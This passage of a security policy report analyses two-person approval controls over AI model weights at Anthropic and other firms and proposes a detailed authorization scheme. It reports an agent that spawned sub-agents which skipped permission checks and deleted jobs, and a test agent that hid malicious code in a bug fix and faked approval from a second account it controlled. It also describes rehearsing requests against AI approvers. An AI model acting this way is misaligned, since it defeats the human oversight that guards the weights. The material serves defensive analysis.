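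Suitable chips are not yet available. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so the task force wants developers to press chipmakers for them early.

Even with such chips, whoever controls the code-signing key could approve a program that releases the weights. The draft's dual-authorization rule emphasizes keys that protect the models, which a developer could read as covering only encryption keys. The signing key should count as equally sensitive, and using it should require approval from several people.

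Signed programs can also be dangerous in combination. For example, a program that rearranges part of a model in memory and one that sends results from that memory to a researcher might each have a legitimate use. If someone runs them in the wrong order, the results could contain weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest that the chips accept programs only in approved sequences. An approver who examined each program separately might miss the danger.

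### Emergencies

RAND says that a developer at SL5 should leave the service down if restoring it would require breaking security policy. It offers no comparable guidance on emergency access for SL3 and SL4. Both levels require qualified security staff on call at all hours, a requirement that starts at SL2, but neither has a break-glass procedure like those SWIFT describes for banks.

SL4's 24-hour delay on changes to interface code could prolong an attack. If the security team finds hackers exploiting a flaw in the code that protects the weights, the repair has to wait a day while the attack continues. RAND provides no exception. A developer could avoid needing one by letting staff shut down the affected interface immediately, which stops the attack without changing any code, while the repair goes through normal review. Customers would lose service for a day, but nobody could quickly alter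 the protections.

The draft standard has no control for emergency access. In its commentary, NIST advises organizations to consider the risks of dual authorization when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response, but the task force adds no instructions. The task force also lists model availability among its security objectives, alongside secrecy and protection from tampering, but does not adopt RAND's rule that security comes first. A developer following only the draft would still have to decide what to do if one of only two available custodians became ill during an outage.

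### Approvals that nobody reads

The two documents contain almost nothing about careless approval of access requests. They specify who must approve, but not what an approver should check, how many requests one person can handle, or how to detect when approvers have stopped reading the requests. Evidence from Citibank and hospitals suggests that these details can matter more than adding another approver.

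Some of RAND's measures would indirectly help multi-party authorization. SL3 requires the code that handles the weights to be as simple as possible, with little material from outside sources, so reviewers have less to read. The outside testers whom RAND recommends at SL3 receive employees' credentials to simulate an insider. Although RAND doesn't propose it, these testers could also submit malicious code changes or false copy requests and count how many the approvers accept. SL4 adds occasional integrity testing of employees. RAND says it is unclear how well this testing predicts misconduct, but that some forms have been shown to deter it.

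The draft standard could make careless approval more common by requiring staff to test and sign all code in the weight enclaves. Suppose 30 researchers each want to run ten small experiments a day on the weights, and a proper review takes ten minutes. With two reviewers per experiment, the reviews would take 100 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 12 people. If a company assigned three people to the job, those reviewers would soon be signing code without reading it.

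As a partial solution, the task force proposes moving experiments out of the enclaves. Developers could also have reviewers approve a general research tool once, then let researchers change only a few settings within fixed limits. Reviewers would have to study the tool carefully, since a flaw in it would affect every later experiment, but they would conduct these reviews a few times a year instead of hundreds of times a day.

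The draft does account for reviewers' capacity when data enters the secure network. Software quarantines suspicious material, and if there is too much for staff to examine, the developer may have them check a sample to test the software. Sampling makes sense there because it can show whether a filter works across thousands of files. It would be a poor way to approve full copies of a model, because a single unexamined request could be a theft.

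## What AI developers have committed to

RAND and the SL5 Task Force describe how developers ought to protect model weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an account of what it does. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic calls this two-party control.

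Anthropic's statements on multi-party authorization go back to 2023 and have changed several times, so they show how firm such a commitment is and whom it covers. Anthropic's practice is not evidence of whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon require a second approver, which only their own documents can show. Similarly, only the text of the European Union's code of practice for AI models can show what these companies are asked to do under it.

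### How two-party control works

The design needs two people, the requester and one approver. Each part addresses a weakness that banks have encountered. A physical key is harder to lend than the passwords that employees at Punjab National Bank apparently shared. Because a second person must authorize each new request, an engineer can't reuse a permission from a project that ended last year. Automatic expiry limits standing access, as does the just-in-time access that Microsoft recommends for administrators.

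Anthropic says the control gives its monitoring staff less to watch, adds peer review, and makes it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights. The last benefit depends on how carefully approvers read the justifications, and the report gives no figures on how many requests they refuse.

Anthropic has a separate process for code changes. In the repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, some changes need additional reviews, every change needs a cryptographic signature, and designated teams own the critical parts. RAND calls for at least two approvals of sensitive code at SL3, but Anthropic does not specify how many it requires.

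In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists two-party control among ten notable protections for weights. Only approved company devices can log in to systems containing weights. Operations on sensitive resources fail if they come from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. Privileged cloud accounts must re-authenticate every hour.

At one gigabit per second, someone who stole a one-hour session could copy 450 gigabytes, almost half of a one-terabyte model. The time limit therefore needs a cap on outgoing data to be effective. In May 2025, Anthropic called its caps preliminary and hoped to lower them until a thief would probably be detected before copying a whole model. By August 2026, it had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

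Anthropic also runs its models in other companies' data centers. It requires these partners to have equivalent protections, including code review by several people, safeguards against insiders and "access approval controls for model deployments". The May 2025 report does not specify whether a partner's approval must come from more than one person.

### How the commitment changed

Anthropic first described two-party control in July 2023, in *Frontier Model Security*, calling it necessary for securing advanced AI systems and comparing it to the two keys that open the most secure vaults. Nobody would have persistent access to production-critical environments, and anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic wanted this for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. It argued that even small AI labs could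 manage it, and suggested that governments require it of the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from.

Two months later, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In it, Anthropic promised a fuller list of security measures once RAND's report on model weights came out. RAND published the report in May 2024, and critics complained that no list followed.

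In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of planned measures that it described as non-binding. The company planned to use multi-party authorization to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights. Temporary access would require a hardware key, a justification and an employee's approval. Anthropic also planned to give researchers tools that don't expose the weights directly, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

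When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had implemented two-party control. The model was its first under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's similarly named SL3.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report extends the approval rule to "other sensitive resources" besides weights. Anthropic redacted part of the description for public safety reasons. The August 2026 report again includes two-party approval among ten controls, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the approval rule has exceptions.

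The table compares what five of Anthropic's documents disclose about the points on which banks' two-person rules have succeeded or failed.

| Document | What needs a second person | People needed | Approver independence | Emergency access | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security post, July 2023 | Access to production-critical environments | Requester and a coworker | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
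| Planned safeguards, October 2024 | High-privilege access to weights; production code | Requester and an approving employee | Not stated for weights; security team reviews infrastructure changes | Not stated | Outside penetration testers |
| ASL-3 report, May 2025 | Access to weights; some code changes | Requester and a second party | Not stated for weights | Not stated, but exceptions and bypasses exist | Audits and penetration tests |
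| Risk report's appendix on weight security, February 2026 | Access to weights and other sensitive resources | Requester and a second employee | Not stated | Not stated; some detail redacted | Not stated |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yearly review of procedures; wider review in some cases |

Anthropic may have a protection that is marked "Not stated" here. A company has good reason to keep its emergency procedure out of public documents, because the details could help an attacker. That reason is weaker for approver independence, because revealing that an approver must not report to the requester's manager would help an attacker very little. Payment companies already work under a published rule of this kind.

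### Commitments and goals

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version as of July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It says the specifics may change, provided the measures stay at least as robust. The policy does not mention two-party control by name.

The firmest obligation concerns disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report describing its safeguards every three to six months. It must then either follow the practices it describes or track and report noteworthy deviations. If it replaced two-party control with something it considered equally strong, it could comply by disclosing the change in the next report. It also promises a "strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk.

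Earlier versions set stricter consequences for weak security. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if a model needed the ASL-3 security standard and the company could not meet it, Anthropic first had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. If these failed, it would delete the model's weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the standard was in place.

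Anthropic dropped this structure in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic changed its earlier commitment to pause, arguing that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since a developer that paused alone might fall behind less careful competitors. Anthropic also found its earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid".

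The complaint about rigidity has some merit. If chips that cannot release weights become available, an approval for each request may matter less, and a fixed list would keep staff busy with an outdated procedure. But nobody has a scale for deciding whether a replacement is "equally robust", so Anthropic would be judging its own substitution. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post by thezvi, objects that the company can change the policy's contents at any time, which makes trust the central principle. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Its board must approve each change in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new text by the date it takes effect.

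The banking rule on trust assets requires at least two custodians and lets each bank decide the rest. Anthropic could similarly promise that no one person will ever be able to copy a complete model, and leave everything else open to revision. Outsiders would then have at least one specific claim to test.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains more ambitious plans, which the company describes as public goals and not hard commitments. As of October 19, 2026, Anthropic aimed to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. It had just added physical security to this goal because it was building more of its own data centers.

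Another goal, due on January 1, 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. This could detect an insider who got past two-party control, but detection would have to be fast to prevent the loss of the weights. Monitoring fell far short of this goal in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic ran a monitor on only 0.2% of one category of its internal traffic. A monitor that samples requests independently at that rate has an 18% chance of checking at least one request from an agent that makes 100.

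The roadmap also shows how goals can slip or change. Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of a project on isolated networks from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on the wider security improvements. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes and soon planned to run models for use in isolated environments, but it had mostly tested how much isolation reduced productivity and had not built matching physical security.

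### The people outside the standard

The ASL-3 security standard excludes most of the people whom two-party control governs. Version 2.2 of the policy counts "internal employees" among the threats that the standard covers, but a footnote divides them into two groups:

- A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. The standard covers this risk.
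- A sophisticated insider has persistent access to these systems or can request time-limited access. The standard does not cover this risk.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends on access, not skill. Any engineer who may request access counts as sophisticated, even a careless one, but a skilled hacker on the sales team does not. The standard therefore does not cover anyone eligible to request access under two-party control.

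The control still applies to these people, and the second approver may well stop one who is dishonest. But Anthropic does not promise this, and a test of whether the company meets ASL-3 would not have to cover this case. Under the standard, two-party control mainly protects against an outsider who has stolen one employee's account, whereas banks designed dual control mainly to protect against the custodians themselves.

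Until May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". When it widened the exclusion that month, it gave its reasons. The standard was meant for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic feared that many people would get such a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It argued that the few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. For models able to automate junior AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which does not require stolen weights.

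A weakness in this argument is that even if few people could steal the weights, one employee could give everyone a copy by posting them online. The standard also covers organized criminals and corporate spies, for whom bribing an employee with access is an obvious method. RAND's experts rated this method as likely to work. But the bribed employee would be a sophisticated insider, so the standard appears not to cover the most promising attack by these groups.

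A small group can also pose a substantial risk. Suppose 200 people can request access and each independently has a 0.1% chance of attempting a theft in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tries is then 18%. If the second approver stops 80% of attempts, the chance of a successful theft falls to 3.9%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that much of an approval rule's benefit can come from stopping thefts by the people whom ASL-3 leaves out.

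In May 2025, Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying that the threats did not warrant protection against these insiders. In its February 2026 risk report, it gave a different reason, writing that defending against them and against the most capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic repeated in August that it did not meet that bar and added that no other frontier developer did either. It also expected the incentive to steal weights to grow, because tighter customer checks and defenses against distillation make it harder to get an unguarded model in other ways.

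Version 3.4 addresses powerful insiders only in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic considers that level of automation plausible as soon as early 2027, but it does not promise to meet the recommendation unilaterally.

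### A dispute over who counts as an insider

Critics have publicly questioned whether Anthropic complied with its own standard. Part of the argument was about the definition of a sophisticated insider, which the critics took to mean someone with authorized access to the weights. Under that definition, a cloud company technician who could reach the machines but has no permission to access the files is not a sophisticated insider, so the standard still requires Anthropic to be well protected against that technician.

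Anthropic's defenders pointed to the policy's wording, which refers to access to "systems that process model weights". A data center's staff have access to such systems, so the exclusion would cover them. Critics replied that this leaves hundreds of people outside the standard, many of them at companies whose interests differ from Anthropic's, and that few readers of the policy would guess this.

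The footnote's literal text supports the defenders, but its placement supports the critics, because it is attached to the words "internal employees" and a reader would not expect it to cover another company's staff. Both readings are defensible, which is a problem in a document meant to let outsiders hold a company to its commitments. Anthropic could settle the matter by saying whether its cloud providers' employees count as insiders and roughly how many people the exclusion covers.

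In October 2024, Anthropic reported some lapses under the policy, including finishing one round of model evaluations three days late and leaving out some basic testing techniques. None of the lapses it listed then concerned access to weights, so they are little help in judging the security claims.

### Exceptions and bypasses

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it acknowledged gaps in its controls. It was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses", improving the metrics it used to make sure staff resolved exceptions on time, and trying to treat risks sooner after they appeared. In its report on the activation, Anthropic did not say how many exceptions there were or whether any affected two-party control.

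Later statements describe progress only in part. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. This was part of a security effort that began in April, for which the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The reduction is good news, but it also means that some accounts still had standing access to systems holding weights nearly three years after Anthropic proposed that nobody should have persistent access to production-critical environments.

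Standing access to a machine does not always include permission to read the weights on it. Some automated accounts need standing access, because a program that loads a model onto a server at 4 a.m. cannot wait for someone to approve each load. Two-party control would not stop a thief who stole that program's credentials, so the developer has to limit what the program can do, for example by letting it load weights only onto registered machines.

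Three incidents in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as ai.rud.is describes them, show how exceptions go wrong. None involved the theft of weights.

The first began when an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with a setting that skipped permission checks. Neither the employee's AI use nor the additional agents were monitored. Staff found out because one of the agents deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm it. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented agents from skipping the checks.

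In the second case, Anthropic had exempted the outside contractors who rate its models' answers from the filters that block dangerous biological information. The exemption lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. A later review of saved transcripts found no evidence of concerning misuse. Emergency access to weights could fail in the same way if the account that bypasses approval can also turn off the alarm.

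In the third incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including the powerful Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026, after the route had been open for several weeks. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip. That response was impressively fast, but the weeks of exposure matter more for protecting weights, because a thief would have needed only hours.

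### Claude as a code reviewer

Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially edits to less sensitive files and minor updates to changes that staff have already approved. It says this keeps the additional reviews from slowing its engineers much. By August 2026, it was also automatically reviewing changes to infrastructure code before they took effect.

This could reduce careless approval. A model does not get bored by repeated requests, and if it handles harmless edits, human reviewers have more time for dangerous ones. But the arrangement depends on sorting changes correctly, because an attacker would try to make a harmful edit look like a minor update to something a person had approved.

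Anthropic has published test results for a related task, in which one Claude model watches for harmful actions by another. According to the February 2026 risk report, the monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples with subtle attacks, all 37 examples in a simpler set from the UK AI Security Institute, and 98% of 46 from another outside group. It also caught all five examples based on real work sessions, though five is too few to show much. Anthropic calls the evaluation an early pilot. The tests did not directly measure how well Claude spots a code change that hides theft by an employee.

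Shared mistakes are a bigger concern than the average detection rate. Anthropic says it increasingly relies on its models to write high-stakes code. If Claude both writes and reviews a change, it may misunderstand the same function both times, much as Citibank's three reviewers misunderstood the same screen. A hacker who finds wording that fools the model could also use it on every review. Claude's review is therefore useful as an extra filter, but a developer should not count it as one of the two approvals.

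AI agents may also try to get around approval rules. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested several models on a hacking exercise, with internet access and their usual safeguards removed. In one run, an agent hid malicious code inside a real bug fix for an open-source project. According to ai.rud.is, it then used a second account it controlled to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. Investigators say an employee at Punjab National Bank exploited the same weakness, which is that one person can use two logins. A developer whose agents can propose code therefore has to prevent them from creating or operating an approver's account.

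### Who can check the claims

Outside auditors have examined some of Anthropic's security. The company holds certifications under several general standards, including ISO 27001 for information security, and says that outside audits of its early ASL-3 design led to important suggestions. It also hires testers to simulate attacks. The May 2025 report omits what the auditors found about two-party control and whether the testers ever tried to get a false request approved.

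Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its risk reports on time without testing whether anyone can access the weights alone.

A deeper outside review of a risk report is required only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and contains redactions that keep readers from assessing the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. The reviewers receive the report with almost no redactions, so they could read the caveats on two-party control that the public cannot.

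Anthropic's independence rules for these reviewers are stricter than anything it has published about approvers. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their reporting chain may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic also gives staff who want to report violations of the policy at least one executive to contact who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic evidently understands how reporting lines can compromise a check, and could require similar independence for access approvals.

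Such reviews can lead to disagreement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined one part of the February 2026 report with access to non-public material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. The section did not cover weight security, but a similar review of the approval system would be more useful than another general certificate. In early 2026, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, ai.rud.is reports. Two-party control could be tested in the same way.

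State laws are starting to add legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From January 1, 2027, New York will require frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

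Anthropic documents its compliance with laws such as SB 53 separately from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Its Transparency Hub lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the policy, and version 3.4 of the policy refers readers to separate documents for SB 53's requirements. Anthropic can revise the policy whenever its board agrees, but its legal duties stay in force until lawmakers change them.

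In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that a law define critical safety incidents to include the unauthorized removal of a model's weights. But developers can report only the thefts they notice, and a developer with poor records might never notice one.

Audits do not depend on the developer noticing a theft, but auditors need a specific commitment to check. If a company's published framework promises only "strong access controls," the company can hardly fail the audit. A promise that two people in different reporting lines approve every full copy of the weights is easy to check. The auditor can sample copies from the storage system's own log, look for two valid approvals of each, and compare the approvers' names with the organization chart.

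## An authorization scheme for weight access, worked through

The scheme below is original to this report and written for an imaginary AI developer. It turns the lessons of the banking cases into rules specific enough for an auditor to check. The developer has several thousand employees and serves a one-terabyte model to customers around the clock. It wants to stop criminals, dishonest employees and the standard operations of leading states, the threats covered by RAND's SL3 and SL4. The quorums and time limits are judgments, and another developer could reasonably choose different ones.

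### Published practice to build on

Much of the engineering is already public. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google's engineers design their systems, and its chapter *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues) covers multi-party authorization.

Barrett and colleagues prefer approving narrow actions to approving broad access. An engineer who is approved to log in to a production machine can do anything the login allows, and the log may show little more than that a session took place. If the approval covers one small function with a fixed effect, the approver knows what will happen and the log records it. Barrett and colleagues also recommend justifications that software can check. If a request cites a ticket number, for example, the system can confirm that the ticket exists and concerns the data in question.

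They warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, or anyone standing over their desk. They advise making sure, before building such a system, that "the technology and social dynamics allow someone to say no".

Cloud companies now offer approval systems. Amazon Web Services (AWS) requires at least three approvers in a team and at least two approvals per request, according to AWS's *Create an approval team*. A request expires after 24 hours, and a failure to respond counts as a refusal. Once a team is active, its administrator can't change the members or the threshold without the team's approval, as AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* explains. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes a product that grants temporary permissions, with up to two successive levels of approval and up to five approvals at each.

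Neither product is enough for weights as it stands. AWS's product protects only a predefined list of operations and carries out approved ones automatically, with no waiting period. Google Cloud's product grants roles, which usually cover many actions. It also works by editing the cloud's access policies, so an administrator who can edit those policies directly can bypass it. The imaginary developer therefore builds its own check into the storage system and borrows only some of the two products' rules.

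### Rules for each action

| Action | Approvals besides the requester | Who may approve | Delay after approval | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference (answering customers) | None | Nobody | None | None |
| Research session behind an output cap | 1 | 15 senior researchers, from a different project | None | Five working days |
| Change to interface code | 2 | 10 engineers, at least one from outside the team that owns the code | One working day | Three days if unused; any edit cancels the approvals |
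| Full copy of the weights | 3 | One person each from infrastructure, security and a neutral department, in a pool of nine | Two working days | One copy, which must start within 24 hours |
| Change to administrator rights or the approval system | 3 | The same nine people | Three working days | Eight hours for temporary rights; one year for an approver's appointment |

As at AWS, any request without enough approvals lapses after 24 hours.

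Ordinary inference needs no approvals because nobody could check every question. The developer relies instead on hard limits, the kind that would have stopped Citigroup's mistaken London trade. A cap on total traffic alone would be too loose. If customers receive 10 billion tokens a day at about four bytes each, 40 gigabytes leave the data center daily. RAND's warnings suggest that the theft of 62.5 gigabytes of a compressed one-terabyte model might be dangerous, and a thief who controlled the serving machines could disguise that much as answers in under two days. The developer therefore also limits most customer accounts to 100 megabytes a day. The thief would then need 625 accounts to finish in a day, which is harder to hide but not impossible.

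A research session lets someone run code near the weights, but all researchers together can remove at most 10 gigabytes of data a year. Removing 62.5 gigabytes would take more than six years at that rate, so one approval is enough. The approver works on a different project because people on the same project often have the same boss. At Punjab National Bank, for example, a junior official was reportedly following his superiors' orders. Sessions expire because people forget to end exceptions, the way Citigroup forgot to restore a trading control it had loosened.

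The rule for interface code is a response to the Bybit theft, in which hackers altered a website's code through one developer's computer. Two reviewers other than the author must sign a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished program, and the servers run only programs signed this way. Any later edit cancels the approvals, as on GitHub, so nobody can add unreviewed code after the review. The one-day delay follows RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4).

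The closest precedent for full copies is the theft of about $285 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Drift on April 1, 2026. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes how the thieves posed as a trading firm from the fall of 2025. They met Drift's staff at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own. Any two of the five members of Drift's security council could approve an administrative action, and the thieves tricked two of them into signing transactions that handed over control of the exchange. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatures never expired and that the thieves used them weeks later. Drift's system then carried out the transactions instantly. Drift attributed the theft to a North Korean group.

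Crowell & Moring recommend a delay of 24 to 72 hours and approval by a majority, such as three of five. The scheme's third approver would have made the deception harder, but people who spent six months befriending two council members might have deceived a third. The delay and the short expiry would probably have helped more. The delay counts only working days because thieves may act at the start of a weekend, as they did at Bangladesh Bank. During the delay, the manager of the receiving site must confirm through a separate channel that they expect the copy, or the request lapses.

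Changes to administrator rights have the strictest rule because of an attack on the medical technology company Stryker in March 2026. The attackers wiped the company's devices with an ordinary command in its device-management software. According to HIPAA Journal, a source told Bleeping Computer that the attackers had taken over one administrator account and used it to create another with wider powers. A week later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) urged organizations to require a second administrator's approval for wiping devices, running scripts and changing roles.

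In the scheme, creating an administrator account would require three approvals and a wait of three working days. This wait is longer than the one for copying the weights, so that weakening the rules first is never a faster way to get a copy. A thief who tried it would have to stay unnoticed for at least three working days before requesting the copy.

### Choosing independent approvers

Three of the nine people in the pool must approve a copy, one from each of three departments. The approver from infrastructure knows whether the project needs another copy. The approver from security checks the destination and the state of the receiving machines. The third comes from a department with no stake in the project's deadline, such as internal audit, and confirms that the request matches an approved project. This rule allows 27 combinations of approvers, compared with 84 if any three people could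 approve, and a thief has to corrupt or deceive someone in each department.

A developer can test whether someone has a stake in the deadline by asking whether a one-month project delay would change their pay, targets or workload. A lawyer who negotiated the launch contract would fail the test, although the legal department as a whole might pass.

The software also checks every approval against the personnel records and rejects it if the approver shares a manager, or a manager's manager, with the requester or another approver. This goes one level further than the payment card industry's rule for key custodians.

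Involving people from separate departments doesn't help if they all use the same kind of laptop under the same central management. Barrett and colleagues call this a key weakness of multi-party authorization in large organizations. Google considered giving people a second, more secure workstation, but found that this was expensive and that interest in maintaining it faded. In its alternative, the requester confirms a risky action on a hardened phone, and a colleague approves it on an ordinary web page. The phone protects against hackers who control the workstations, and the colleague's approval protects against a dishonest requester.

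The hypothetical developer uses that arrangement for research sessions. Copies and administrative changes are rare enough to justify stricter controls, so all three approvers sign them on dedicated devices, each of which generates its own description of the request.

### Software agents as requesters and approvers

Some companies already let software request access and approve it. Google Cloud accepts requests from AI agents and from service accounts, which are logins for programs. Either can also approve requests if an administrator turns on a setting that is off by default, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Privileged Access Manager settings*. Since September 2026, an approval from GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, can count toward the approvals a code change needs. This is also off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review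 can now approve pull requests* (2026).

The developer should let agents make requests. Otherwise, employees would lend agents their own logins, and the log would no longer show who did what. Each agent gets its own account and a named employee responsible for it. That employee counts as the requester and so can't approve the agent's requests. Under a similar rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a user's approval doesn't count for a change that Copilot wrote for them.

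Agents may request research sessions and code changes. A person must request full copies or administrator rights, which are needed rarely enough for this to be practical. The program that loads weights onto servers has standing permission, but only for registered machines.

An agent's code also shouldn't run near the weights until a person has approved it. GitHub normally holds automated workflows on Copilot's changes until a person approves them, because the workflows may have access to secrets. In March 2026 it let administrators skip this step because waiting slowed the work, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Skipping approval may be reasonable for an ordinary website, but not for code that handles weights.

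There is a reasonable case for counting an agent as an approver, because it is available at any hour and has no career for a manager to threaten. Google Cloud suggests having agents check requests against tickets to avoid slow manual checks.

But whoever can edit an agent's instructions controls its vote, so counting the agent as an approver would give its administrator an approval. If the agent runs on a model that the public can use, attackers can also rewrite a malicious request thousands of times in private until the model accepts it and then submit that version, which they can't do with a human approver.

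In the scheme, an agent can block a request, but its approval never counts toward the quorum, because an agent is useful as an extra check but dangerous as a replacement for a human approver. Suppose each human approver independently misses 20% of malicious requests and the agent misses 10%. Two humans together miss 4%, and adding the agent lowers that to 0.4%. If attackers rehearse until the agent always approves their requests, the miss rate returns to 4%. If the agent had replaced one of the humans, the miss rate after the same rehearsal would be 20%.

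### Emergency powers

Anyone on duty may act alone to revoke a person's access, cancel a pending request or take the service offline. Opening the emergency repair account takes two people. No emergency procedure can copy the weights to a new place or raise a limit on outgoing data.

No one may take an irreversible action alone. The attack on Stryker shows how much damage a legitimate command can do, so deleting the weights requires the same three approvals as copying them.

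Engineers can use the repair account to restart machines, correct settings and restore an earlier version of the software. They don't have to wait a working day to restore a version, because reviewers have already approved its fingerprint. Security staff have to remove versions with known flaws from the approved list, or an attacker could use the repair account to restore one.

These powers are narrower than the break-glass route that Barrett and colleagues describe, which bypasses the authorization system completely. Google needs such a route in case that system fails and locks everyone out. The imaginary developer can tolerate being unable to copy weights for a few days, as long as an encrypted copy is already stored at a second site. For ordinary backups, AWS lets an approval team release the data to a new account if the main one is compromised. With weights, a thief would try to obtain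 just such a release by faking an emergency.

Google allows emergency access to its network controls only from certain rooms with extra physical security. If the developer did the same and engineers had to drive in from home, each night-time outage might last 40 minutes longer. With 12 such outages a year, that would add eight hours of lost service, or $16 million at $2 million an hour. Keeping two engineers on site at all hours would take about ten people and might cost $4 million a year, so the developer should pay for the round-the-clock staffing.

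The restrictions still cost some service:

- A second person's check adds ten minutes to each of the 12 outages, or two hours a year.
- Two mistaken shutdowns by one person, lasting an hour each, add another two hours.
- If the developer loses its main site once in ten years and the second site fails to take over in one case out of ten, waiting about three days for a new copy adds an average of 0.7 hours a year.

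The total is just under five hours a year, or roughly $9 million, plus the cost of the night shift. Without the second site, the last item would grow to about seven hours a year. The inputs are all guesses, but they suggest that a developer can afford the ban on emergency exports only if it prepares a standby copy.

### A colluding pair and a compromised server

Two dishonest researchers can open a research session, because one can request it and the other approve it. The output cap then limits what they can take.

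For a code change, the author and one reviewer still have to deceive the second reviewer. If that reviewer misses 20% of malicious changes, and each of four people notified during the delay has a 30% chance of recognizing the fraud, the change gets through about 5% of the time (0.2 × 0.7⁴). For a full copy, a requester and one approver have to deceive two more people, which lowers the chance to about 1%. Both figures assume that people make mistakes independently, but a good cover story could fool several of them at once, as it did at Drift.

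The two engineers on the night shift are probably the most dangerous pair. With the repair account, they could read the weights from a serving machine's memory and try to send them out, so the data limits are the main remaining barrier. Different administrators must therefore control the network equipment that enforces those limits, and the repair account must have no rights on it.

Next, suppose hackers control the approval website and have administrator rights on its server. They can delay or hide requests, but they can't forge approvals because the approvers sign on separate devices. The storage system sends the notices about pending copies, so the hackers can't suppress those either.

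A recent AWS fix shows why the signing devices matter. Until February 2026, people who administered the login system could reset an approver's credentials and vote in that person's name. AWS now emails each approver a six-digit code that they must enter to vote (AWS, 2026). This prevents impersonation only if the same administrators can't read the approvers' email. A code also wouldn't stop a corrupted website from deceiving approvers, as one did at Bybit.

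### An outage at 3 a.m.

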